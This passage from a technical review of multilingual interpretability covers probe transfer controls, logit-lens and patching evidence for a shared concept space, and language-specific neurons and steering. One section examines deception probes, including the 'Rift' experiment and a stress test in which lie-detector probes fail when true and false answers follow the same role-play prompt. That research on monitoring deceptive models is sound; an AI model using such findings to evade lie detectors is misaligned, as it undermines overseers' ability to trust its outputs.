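| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording learned from the training statements was useless on the test statements, but the probes were nearly perfect. In the first row, they achieved 94% of the possible improvement. This is good evidence that the probes detect something beyond the wording.

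The floor of 0.00 means that the wording-only classifier got every test statement wrong. A large first number usually means that a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false, so the wording was still highly informative, but the cue had reversed. The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 suggests that it had learned much the same cue. The 70B probe's 0.55 is far above the floor but barely better than guessing, so Garg doesn't apply the formula to such cases.

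The floor of 0.35 has a different cause. The negated dataset repeats every city-country pair with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a classifier that had memorised the pairs was often wrong. Translation keeps the label, so if "Lyon" and "France" appear unchanged in a Spanish test set, a memorised pair gives the right answer and raises the floor above chance. All translations of a fact should therefore go into the same set, either training or test.

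The accuracy a classifier can reach from wording alone also differs between languages. In Kokot and Poelman's experiment, the best wording-only classifier identified the type of question correctly 97.4% of the time in Arabic, which can mark yes/no questions with a special particle. The best probe reached 85.7%. In Japanese, where both types can end in the same particle, the wording-only classifier reached 64.1% and the probe 82.6%. A probe accuracy of 80% would therefore be strong evidence in Japanese but not in Arabic.

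When a classifier that uses only surface text scores near chance, this is weaker evidence against a confounding cue if the test is across languages than if it is within one. A classifier trained on English character sequences will usually score near chance on Chinese text, unless names, digits or English instructions give it something to use. But a language model can recognise that a Chinese sentence means "let's play a game", so a cue of that kind can carry over even when the two texts share no characters.

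### What the other controls exclude

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled translation pairs | Similarity between any two sets of sentences | Names, digits and length common to a sentence and its translation |
| Random directions | Effects of any push of the same size | Whether the direction tracks the intended concept |
| Length matching | Differences in the number of tokens | Differences in what the tokens are |
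| Probe trained in the target language | Failure to read the concept there at all | Why such a failure occurs |
| Back-translation | Some loss of meaning in translation | Errors that reverse on the way back |
| Native text | Translated wording and templates | Differences in topic and genre |

A shuffled-pair test compares English sentences with their translations, then with the same translations in random order. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using models that had each learned only one language. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same sentences relative to one another, with 1 meaning identical arrangements. Similarity averaged 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 for shuffled ones.

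The shuffled baseline differs between languages. At the middle layer, English–Swahili and English–Amharic had similarities of 0.82 and 0.81, but their shuffled baselines were 0.24 and 0.41. Less of the Amharic similarity therefore depends on matching meanings.

Random directions provide a baseline for steering experiments. Without one, researchers might mistake a model's general sensitivity to disturbance for a shared concept. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, steered XGLM-1.7B with grammaticality directions from 17 languages and measured how much this increased the model's preference for grammatical sentences. Directions from every language worked better, on average, in the other languages than random directions of the same size. Random directions also tended to have more effect between distant languages, although this trend wasn't statistically significant. Rahbar suggests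 probes trained on shuffled labels as a stricter control, because they account for how real activations are distributed.

The same experiment shows why a target language needs its own probe. Rahbar's probes performed at or below chance in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic even when trained and tested in the same language. Nearly all the languages had 180 training examples, so a difference in the amount of probe data can't be the reason. Since the Hindi probe also fails in Hindi, an English probe's failure there isn't evidence about whether the two languages share a direction. Probes trained at a different layer or token might work.

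Comparisons across many languages also need the right sample size. The 17 languages form 272 ordered pairs, but these pairs are not independent because each language appears in 32 of them. Steering seemed to weaken with the distance between languages when the pairs were treated as independent (*p* = 0.0006), but the trend was not significant when the languages were treated as the units (*p* = 0.155).

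Researchers can check the Swahili texts by back-translation, translating them back into English and running the English probe on the results. If the probe does as well as on the originals, the translations probably kept the concept, and a failure in Swahili probably has some other cause. If it does worse, either the translation into Swahili or the one back into English may have lost the concept. Native texts, written by speakers of the language, avoid translation, but their topics may differ from those of the English texts, and culturally adapted prompts change more than the language. An experiment with both translated and native texts is more convincing than one with either alone.

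### A hard case: the *Rift* deception probe

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports what looks like ideal transfer. For each fact about a capital city, one prompt led Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer honestly and another led it to lie, usually as part of a role-play. A probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

Lie prompts were much longer than honest ones (72.9 tokens compared with 42.8), so Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts in every language until the lengths matched. The AUROC remained 1.000, which rules out the number of tokens and the position of the last one as the explanation. The prompts are also paired so that each city appears with both labels, so a city's name alone can't indicate the label.

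But one kind of prompt still had a role-play instruction, while the other now had filler, which may itself have become a cue. In a related test on English prompts, the filler was "Note:" repeated. Padding greatly increased the difference between honest and lying prompts in another model, Phi-3, and the AUROC of a probe transferred from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Nyoma considers the Phi-3 case unresolved.

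The way the experiment represented activations may also favour transfer. Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations of 48 English prompts. This largely discards any component perpendicular to all 48, which could include some of the language-dependent part of a direction.

The role-play instruction is the most serious problem, and Nyoma raises it about a similar English experiment on different subjects. Work on other probes suggests how much it could matter. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which gave true answers as an ordinary assistant and false ones in roles such as a conspiracy theorist. Most of the probes did well when each answer followed its own prompt. When the true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to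 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438, while others barely changed.

Nyoma also tested a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other, within the same model family, had an average AUROC of 0.873. The role-play template therefore isn't the whole explanation, though both formats tell the model to say something false. The steering results, however, support the role-play explanation. Adding the deception direction to honest runs didn't produce a plausible false answer for any of the eight facts tested. Instead, the model drifted into incoherent text in the style of fiction, such as "Snowfall" for Mount Everest.

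The languages may well share a direction here, but it could represent fiction or following an instruction to deceive. A better test would use the same role-play instruction before both true and false answers, keep each prompt entirely in one language, and apply the English probe to the Russian prompts.

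## The shared concept space in the middle layers

According to a widely held account, a multilingual model processes text in three stages. The early layers combine tokens into words and map them to meanings. The middle layers process those meanings in a form common to all languages, and the last layers turn the result into words of the output language. If this is right, an English concept direction is most likely to work on Swahili text in the middle layers. Researchers have tested the account by comparing activations, by decoding middle-layer activations directly into tokens, and by copying activations from one prompt to another. Copying gives the strongest evidence because it shows what the later layers use.

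### Similar activations for the same meaning

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) named the common space after a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain links knowledge from sight, hearing and other sources. They hypothesized that inputs with the same meaning have similar activations in the middle layers, whatever their language, and that these activations lie close to words of the language that dominated the model's training.

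To test the first part, they took 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences and computed the cosine similarity of the last-token activations at each layer. Translations were more similar than the average for sentences that weren't translations of each other, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama-2 and Llama-3, which learned mostly from English, for Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, and for BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced. Similar tests gave similar results for arithmetic written in symbols and in words ("5+3" and "five plus three") and, in models that process images, for pictures and their captions.

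The comparison used the activations directly, without rotating one language's to fit the other's. This is stricter than comparing only how the sentences are arranged relative to one another, which Zhou and colleagues found to be similar even between models that had each learned a single language. But translated sentences often share names and digits, which could explain some of the similarity, and the later layers might not use whatever makes the activations similar.

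### Decoding the middle layers early

After its last layer, a model scores the final activation along an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, just as a probe scores a text along a concept direction. The model then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Activations have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so researchers can apply the same scoring to a middle layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there, a method called the logit lens.

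Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" ("flower") and left the Chinese for the model to fill in. The test words were single tokens in both Chinese and English, so the researchers could read off the probability of each version. In the 80-layer model, they found three phases:

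| Layers | Tokens the logit lens shows | Proposed stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Nearly equal probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Working out the input |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English word, "flower" | Working with the concept |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word, "花" | Choosing the output word |

Although the prompt contained no English, Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with concepts that are biased towards English, rather than translating the French into English words and then into Chinese. They measured how closely the activations aligned with the output vectors, and the alignment stayed low until about layer 70. Much of the activation therefore lay in directions that hardly affect the predicted token, and the logit lens doesn't show what those directions contain.

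A small example, adapted from their sketch, shows how a neutral activation can look English. Suppose activations have three numbers. The first represents language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second represents the concept, and the third represents other information. Let the output vector of "flower" be (−1, 3, 0) and that of "花" be (2, 2, 0). A middle-layer activation of (0, 2, 5) is neutral between the languages, but "flower" scores 6 and "花" scores 4 because "flower" has the larger concept value. With only these two tokens to choose from, the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 88%. The 5 affects neither score, although later layers may use it. If the last layers then move the activation to (2, 2, 0), "flower" scores 4 and "花" scores 8, which gives the Chinese word a probability of 98%.

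The tokenizer's vocabulary also affects the result. When the task was to repeat a word, English appeared before the target language in most cases, but English and Chinese rose together. Every Chinese test word had its own token, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

### Copying a concept from one prompt to another

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy an activation from the first run into the second. The later layers then continue from the copied activation. If the second run's answer changes, those layers must be using something in that activation.

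Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, began with two translation prompts for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

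| Layer of the copied activation | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The last token carried the output language by layer 12 but the concept only from about layer 16, so language and concept can change separately. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the reverse for factual questions.

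This result is consistent with a language-neutral concept of a book. It is also consistent with a representation of the German word for "book", which the model then translates with machinery specific to German and Italian. The next experiment was designed to tell these apart:

1. The researchers wrote five prompts that translate "book" between different languages. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean.
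2. At each layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of the word for "book" and averaged the five activations.
3. They ran the prompt that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. At the last token of the French word for "lemon", they replaced the activation with the average, from a chosen layer through to the last one.
4. They checked which word the model predicted.

When the replacement began at any layer up to 15, the model predicted "book" in Chinese with high probability. After layer 15, the replacement came too late because the last token of the prompt had already picked up "lemon". The averaged activation worked better than an activation from a single prompt, and the researchers found the same improvement in five other models, including Aya 23, which was built to be multilingual. If each language had its own incompatible representation of a book, the later layers shouldn't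 have been able to use the average.

The experiment shows that the language-general part of a concept is enough for the later layers to produce the right word. It doesn't show that the language-dependent part is zero, because averaging across languages shrinks that part. The improvement from averaging may even be evidence that the language-dependent part wasn't zero. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such improvement, so the benefit seems to come from combining languages. One possible reason is that words can be ambiguous. The German word "Schloss", for example, can mean a castle or a lock, and an average over several languages would favour the meaning they have in common.

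One weakness of the design is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the correct answer, so the average contained some of the activation for the word the model had to produce. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because copying activations from the German prompt alone also produced Chinese answers. In a follow-up, the researchers inserted averaged activations into prompts that asked for a definition. For English definitions, none of the source words were English, yet the definitions were about as good as those the model gave when asked directly, or better.

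These results all concern simple concepts with dictionary translations. Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. As with Mathewson's word list, the results may not extend to truth or harmfulness. A model could have a language-neutral concept of a book and still represent harmfulness differently in English and Swahili. The experiment also replaces an entire activation, whereas a monitor or steering vector uses one direction.

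### Scripts and the instruction to translate

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used patching to test whether the script matters. They copied the activation of a Hindi word, written either in its own script or in Latin letters, into a prompt that translated a different word from Malayalam into Italian. Both versions led Gemma-2 9B to predict the copied concept in Italian with nearly the same probabilities. The match was equally close when they averaged over several Indian languages. The common representation therefore doesn't depend on the languages sharing a script.

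Saji and colleagues also found what they call latent romanisation. When models wrote in a non-Latin script, the logit lens sometimes showed pieces of the word in Latin letters a few layers before the native script replaced them. For example, when Llama-2 7B produced "darwaza", the Hindi word for "door", the piece "aza" appeared between layers 20 and 29. The effect occurred in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese.

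Romanisation was occasional and much more common near the end of a word than at the beginning. At the first token, a romanised piece had a probability above 0.1 in at most about 1% of cases at any layer, compared with up to about 20% at the last token. The model has already selected a word by the last token, so romanisation is better evidence of how it spells the word than of how it represents the concept. Still, it shows that a Latin-script token in the late layers is not necessarily English.

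The representation of the instruction to translate also seems to be partly shared across languages. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. A function vector is a direction that represents a task, such as translating, rather than a concept. The researchers built theirs from attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention step in each layer. They shuffled the example translations in a prompt so that the words no longer matched. For each head, they then inserted its average output from correct prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability most.

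The researchers extracted one vector each from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs, and tested them on 120 other English words in ten languages. Each vector moved the correct translation up the model's ranking in all ten, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. With the word "password", for example, it raised the probability of the Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations at once. Of the ten most useful heads, eight were the same for every translation direction in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya. Removing a vector's direction instead of adding it made translations worse in several languages, but changed accuracy on general tests by no more than three percentage points.

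So these models seem to represent "translate this" partly separately from "into French". The results don't show that the models translate well with the vector, because a word that rises from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large gain. Since every source word was English, we also can't tell whether translation from Swahili into Hindi would use the same heads or pass through English.

### English or neutral?

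*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) describes three kinds of space a model might work in: one centred on English or whichever language dominated its training, a neutral one, or a separate one for each input language. The patching results largely rule out fully separate spaces for simple concepts, so the dispute is mostly between the first two.

The logit lens results depend on the training data. When Llama-3 read Chinese Wikipedia text, Wu and colleagues found that the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token from about layer 17 to layer 31. When Baichuan-2 read English text, Chinese tokens were instead more prominent in some layers. BLOOM had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly meaningless symbols. Translations still had similar activations in BLOOM, so a model can have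 a common space without a dominant language that the logit lens can detect.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) examines translation from English into other languages, but does not settle the question. With Russian as the target, the combined probability of Cyrillic tokens was at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.97 by layer 33. With Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of Latin-script tokens rose much earlier, from layer 16, and that of English function words such as "the" peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 before falling. The paper concludes from both the logit lens and patching that the earlier rise reflects a default to English and other high-resource Latin-script languages, not a choice of the target language. Since all the source words were English, some of the English may have come from the prompt.

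For mathematical reasoning, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that high-resource languages are more similar to English internally, and interprets this as convergence on an English-centred pathway. The same similarity would appear if high-resource languages all lay close to a neutral centre. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether these languages are closer to English than to one another. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) finds that Qwen-3 shifts towards English tokens at earlier layers than both CAT-Thinking and Swallow, a model with extra training on Japanese. Swallow and CAT-Thinking were alike through most layers, but Swallow ended on English tokens and CAT-Thinking on non-English ones, so models can look similar in the middle layers and still produce different output languages.

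**The case for English.** Schut and colleagues studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models complete 720 prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used GPT-4o to judge whether an English equivalent of each word appeared among the tokens decoded from earlier layers. An English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles rarely appeared in English. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, for example, the decoded tokens included "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English equivalent for "du" or "le".

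Their second experiment used steering. For each of 72 words, such as "animal", they had ten sentences in each language. They computed a topic vector as the difference in means between these and contrasting sentences, then steered with both this vector and a second one that encouraged the desired output language. A trial counted as a success if the sentence contained the target word and hadn't become repetitive or nonsensical. Topic vectors from English generally worked better than those from any other language, including the output language.

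Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly neutral space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. That would follow if every vector estimated its concept equally well, but English vectors may be more accurate. With Llama's tokeniser, the test words averaged 1.4 tokens in English and about 2.1 in German and Dutch, so the English activations may have captured each concept more reliably. The models were also trained on far more English data. The choice of layer may have favoured English vectors too, because the researchers tried every fifth layer and reported the best ones, and English vectors worked across the widest range of layers.

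Other steering results give English less of an advantage. Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama-3, using the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad" or their translations. The English vector was about as effective as the one from the text's own language. Liu and colleagues found that, for figurative language, an average over other languages beat the English direction even for English output, which is also hard to explain if English directions are always best. The model and concepts differed from those of Schut and colleagues, though, so the comparison isn't direct.

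Schut and colleagues' own data include signs of a common representation. Topic vectors for the same word in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Adding a language vector brought them closer together, which suggests that some of the difference comes from the language rather than the topic.

They also mixed activations from questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" in two languages. If an activation is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, then a mixture with a share α of Dutch should be

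Ottawa + α × Dutch + (1 − α) × English

The fact should stay the same for any α, and only the language of the answer should change. The results roughly fit this. Accuracy on the mixtures generally fell between the accuracies in the two original languages, but all four models were most likely to answer in English. This could mean that the common space is closer to English, or that the last layers can produce English words from a weaker signal.

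An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku separates these two steps more clearly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke down its activations into features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced how the features affected one another. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites together activated a feature for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the question and helped select the word for "large" in that language.

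The researchers could change the operation, the word, and the language separately. When they replaced "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, the answer changed to match. Some of these changes required raising features to about four times their normal activation, so those results are better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of how the model normally works. The researchers also found that English was the default language, even though all three languages shared the concept features.

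These results fit a common concept space biased towards English better than they fit a model that translates everything into English. The logit lens can show English words even when the activation is language-neutral, and BLOOM's translations align without a clearly dominant language. The advantage of English steering vectors is the best evidence that English plays a stronger role. Researchers could test whether this advantage reflects the space or just the quality of the vectors by comparing English vectors with averages over other languages, using enough sentences to make all the estimates equally reliable.

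## Where language-specific information is found

Recent studies seem to disagree about which layers contain information about the language of the text. We might expect the middle layers to contain little of it if they represent concepts in a largely common form. One study finds language-specific structure mostly in the later layers. Another finds that the language can be identified from every layer after the embedding (the vectors that the tokens start from), and a third, from October 2026, finds language-specific information "everywhere". Differences in what the studies measured explain much of the disagreement.

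### Later layers, all layers or everywhere

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 questions in 32 languages to test how well researchers can make a model answer in a chosen language. To find where language-specific information is located in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team averaged the model's activations over 10 million tokens per language and used these averages to build a vector for each language. The cosine similarity between the vectors fell steadily through the model's 32 layers and was lowest in layers 22 to 32. Neurons that responded selectively to one language were concentrated in layers 24 to 28.

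Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of six models to identify which of five languages a sentence was in from its last token. At the embedding, the probes did no better than chance (20%), but after one layer their average accuracy was between 93% and 100%, depending on the model. This is probably because sentences in different languages can end in the same token, such as a full stop, which doesn't indicate the language until attention brings in information from the rest of the sentence. Kim and Lee write that accuracy exceeded 90% at all later layers, but by their own figures, the average over the layers of GPT-OSS-20B was 85.5%, and only 71.6% for Chinese.

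Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged Llama 3.2 1B's activations over all the tokens of a sentence. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of the model's 16 layers, at least 98% of European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French were closer to the average of their own language than to that of another. They also trained a classifier to distinguish about 200 languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

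### Decoding a language, responding to it and causing it

A probe may be able to decode the language from a layer's activations, individual units may respond selectively to a language, and a component may cause the model to write in that language. Any of these can be true without the others.

The studies largely agree on decoding. Gurgurov and colleagues' own probes were more than 99% accurate from layer 14 onwards. Accuracy that high can't show whether later layers separate the languages further. For example, if two languages' averages are 4 units apart and every text is within 1 unit of its language's average, a probe makes no mistakes. It still makes none if a later layer moves the averages 10 units apart.

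Decoding a language from activations is also weak evidence that the model uses it, because the tokens themselves differ between languages and the residual stream carries them forward. Martins and Dunn tested whether context also affects the activations. They took 70 sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), and put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one. The activations of the ambiguous sentence shifted, although its tokens were the same. The shift was larger in the middle layers than in the first and last, so the middle layers seem to pick up the language from context.

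Most searches for selective units build on a 2024 paper by Tang and colleagues, *Language-Specific Neurons*. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network. The method measures how often each neuron is active in each language, rescales these rates so that they sum to 1, and computes their entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*. For a neuron that is active on 30% of tokens in Chinese and 1% of tokens in each of English and Spanish, the rescaled rates are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and the entropy is 0.28. A neuron equally active in all three languages would score 1.10. Tang and colleagues found low-entropy neurons mainly in the first and last layers, and switching off a language's neurons made the model worse at that language.

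The original method counts a neuron as active whenever its value is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the whole range of values, including negative ones. Switching off neurons chosen this way damaged the model's performance in the target language up to 4.9 times as much per neuron.

Information can be decodable from a model even when no single neuron is selective for it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, examined 939,008 neurons in three chat models. A probe could distinguish four groups of academic subjects with over 85% accuracy, yet no neuron had more than 60% of its activity on one group. For English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1% of neurons exceeded that threshold. The researchers suggest that languages develop their own neurons because their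 tokens largely differ, whereas English texts on biology and physics share most of their tokens.

Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for each of English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Compared with switching off random neurons, this lowered the typical probability the model gave to the next token in that language by a factor of about 6 to 29, depending on the model. The other languages were almost unaffected. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, as in *CLaS-Bench*, while those for English and code were spread evenly across layers.

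*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) reports less favourable results for selective neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, switching off the Chinese neurons found by Tang and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on a Chinese exam only from 34.7% to 34.1%, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 31.7%. Le and Li's own method, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output, worked better for Vietnamese, where accuracy fell from 37.2% to 22.3%. But switching off those neurons also lowered the model's English score by 10.6 points, and switching off the Chinese neurons found by the same method had less effect than switching off random ones.

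The type of test may explain part of the conflict. A multiple-choice exam requires the model to understand Chinese but output only a letter, whereas Armstrong and colleagues measured how well it predicts running text. Neurons in the final layers that help produce Chinese words would matter much more for running text. Even for running text, the model seems to rely on many neurons to produce words in a particular language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes neurons that separate Arabic perfectly from other languages, but no single neuron that controls the output language.

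*Language Defaults Before Content* shows that a feature or direction can be selective for a language without controlling the output language, and vice versa. In Gemma-3-4B, the researchers took translation prompts that the model handled badly and inserted, at the last token, activations from prompts that it had translated well into English. Around layer 16, this switched most outputs to English, even when the inserted activation came from an unrelated sentence. Adding the difference between the two groups' average activations also caused the switch, so a single direction is enough. Yet the 50 most relevant features of a sparse autoencoder captured only about half of that direction, and steering with hand-checked features did not change the output language.

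The researchers found that at layers 24 and 25, fifty features captured over 90% of the difference between closely related target languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, but inserting the entire activation switched the language in only 6 to 7% of cases. By these layers, the choice of language may depend on other tokens.

A push works best in different layers from those where languages separate most. In *CLaS-Bench*, a weak push in the early layers was enough to switch the output language, while pushes at around layer 20 had to be five times as strong. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, so a push of fixed size is relatively weaker in later layers. An early push can also affect all the later layers.

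### Switching the output language

The simplest language vector is the target language's average activation minus the source language's, or o(target) − o(source) in the earlier notation for language offsets. Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this vector, for example to make it answer a Russian question in English. They compared this method with others, each at its best settings. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for answers in the right language and one for relevance, so the score is low if either is low.

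| Method | Average, 32 languages | Chinese | Swahili | Tibetan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 84.5 | 97.6 | 49.8 | 8.5 |
| Selective neurons | 80.1 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 7.6 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 33.5 |
| Direction from a probe | 48.6 | 92.3 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 42.3 | 85.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The difference in means worked best on average, but for Swahili and Tibetan a plain instruction such as "Respond in Swahili" worked much better. The probe directions did poorly for most languages even though the probes were almost perfectly accurate. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering.

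Sparse features can work better if researchers choose them carefully. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, used the following method:

1. They took 100 sentences in the target language and made 100 sequences of random tokens of similar length.
2. They ran both sets through the model and a sparse autoencoder, and listed the features that were active in every real sentence.
3. They removed the features that were also active in every random sequence, since these respond to general properties of text such as punctuation.
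4. They added up the directions of the strongest remaining features, weighted by their average activation, and steered with the result.

Usually fewer than five features per language remained. Skipping the third step made the model about 18 times less likely to write in the right language. Removing two of a language's features from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting text in that language but not in others, and the effect was generally larger in later layers. This test used only five languages, and Portuguese was the only Romance language among them, so a "Portuguese" feature might also respond to Spanish.

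English was the exception. It had few features of its own, and removing them changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts. This may also be why *Language Defaults Before Content* found no sparse features that switched the output to English.

As a steering method, LangFIR was only slightly better than the difference in means. On a combined measure of translation quality and correct language, LangFIR averaged 21.8 and the difference in means averaged 20.5, while naming the target language in the prompt scored 30.8. But naming the language worked badly when the model had to answer questions about an English passage, because the model nearly always continued in English.

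### Why related languages cluster

In *CLaS-Bench*, Romance, Germanic and Slavic languages each formed a group of similar vectors. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* measured the similarity between language vectors using parallel texts at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vectors for Hindi and Urdu had a cosine similarity of 0.976, and those for Catalan and Galician 0.973. Related languages tend to have similar function words, endings and word order, which all affect a language's average. A shared script can't be the whole explanation, because Hindi and Urdu use different scripts.

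Some groups don't follow language families. Bulgarian was closest to Greek, and Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese were grouped together. The absolute similarities are also hard to interpret because each vector is o(*L*) − o(English), and the shared English term tends to make the vectors look more alike.

The clusters have some practical effect. The researchers gave the model maths problems in 12 languages with worked examples in English, and shifted the prompt's activations with a language vector. Using each language's own vector raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 65.9%. The vector of the most similar language gave 63.6%, that of the least similar 62.1%, and a random one 62.4%.

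### Whether syntax is separable from language

A language vector combines everything that differs between two languages on average. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) asks whether word order can be separated from the rest. In French, the noun usually comes before the adjective ("voiture verte", "green car"), and in Dutch it comes after. The researchers gave the model a prompt for translating "green car" into French, stopping just before the noun phrase. They then copied in activations from a prompt for translating "red chair" into Dutch. In Llama 3 8B, the most probable next word changed in steps:

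| Layer of the copied activation | Next word | What came from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 | "voiture" (French, "car") | Nothing |
| 14–16 | "verte" (French, "green") | Word order |
| 17–18 | "groene" (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | "rode" (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and content |

The paper tested three models on three kinds of construction. In eight of the nine combinations, the effect on word order alone peaked at an earlier layer than the effect on language, which peaked before the effect on content. But most steps were much less clear than in this example. For words that reflect a change in word order alone, copying an activation raised the probability by at most 0.10 on average, and by 0.02 or less in mGPT, the smallest model. The order of language and content is also unsettled, because *Language Defaults Before Content* places the choice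 between languages other than English after the content.

In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, one attention head had an especially strong effect on word order and a much weaker effect on the language, but its average activations did not cluster by word order. The same component can therefore do the same job in several languages without using similar directions, so a low cosine similarity between two languages' directions doesn't prove that the model processes the languages separately.

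### Erasing language identity

Researchers can also try to remove information about the language from the activations. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, guarantees that no linear classifier can then identify the language better than by giving the same answer every time. This holds exactly when all the languages have the same average activation. Per-language centring achieves that too, but it requires knowing the language of each text, whereas LEACE applies the same transformation to all texts. It removes the directions along which the languages' averages differ, at most 11 for 12 languages, and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible.

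Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, fitted LEACE to sentences in 12 languages. The part of a sentence's representation that remained after LEACE was more similar to that of its translation than to those of other sentences in the same language. The part that LEACE removed was almost the same for every sentence in a language.

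Some traces of language remain after LEACE is applied. Sentences in six languages not used for fitting still clustered somewhat by language, and a non-linear classifier might detect more. LEACE's guarantee also covers only the sentence averages it was fitted to, not individual tokens.

Their method, CAROT, uses this split to improve answers. It matches the tokens of a question with those of its English translation, removes the language part of each activation, moves the rest towards its English match, and then adds the language part back. On factual questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 56.8% to 68.0%, while the share of answers in the language of the question fell only from 93.7% to 90.4%. The later layers can therefore combine content from English with the language part of another language's activations.

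### Language information and concept directions

A probe that recognises Swahili detects the language offset, which cancels out of a concept direction. Martins and Dunn accept that the layers where they could decode the language may also contain language-neutral concepts. Finding language information at a layer is therefore not evidence that the concept directions there differ between languages.

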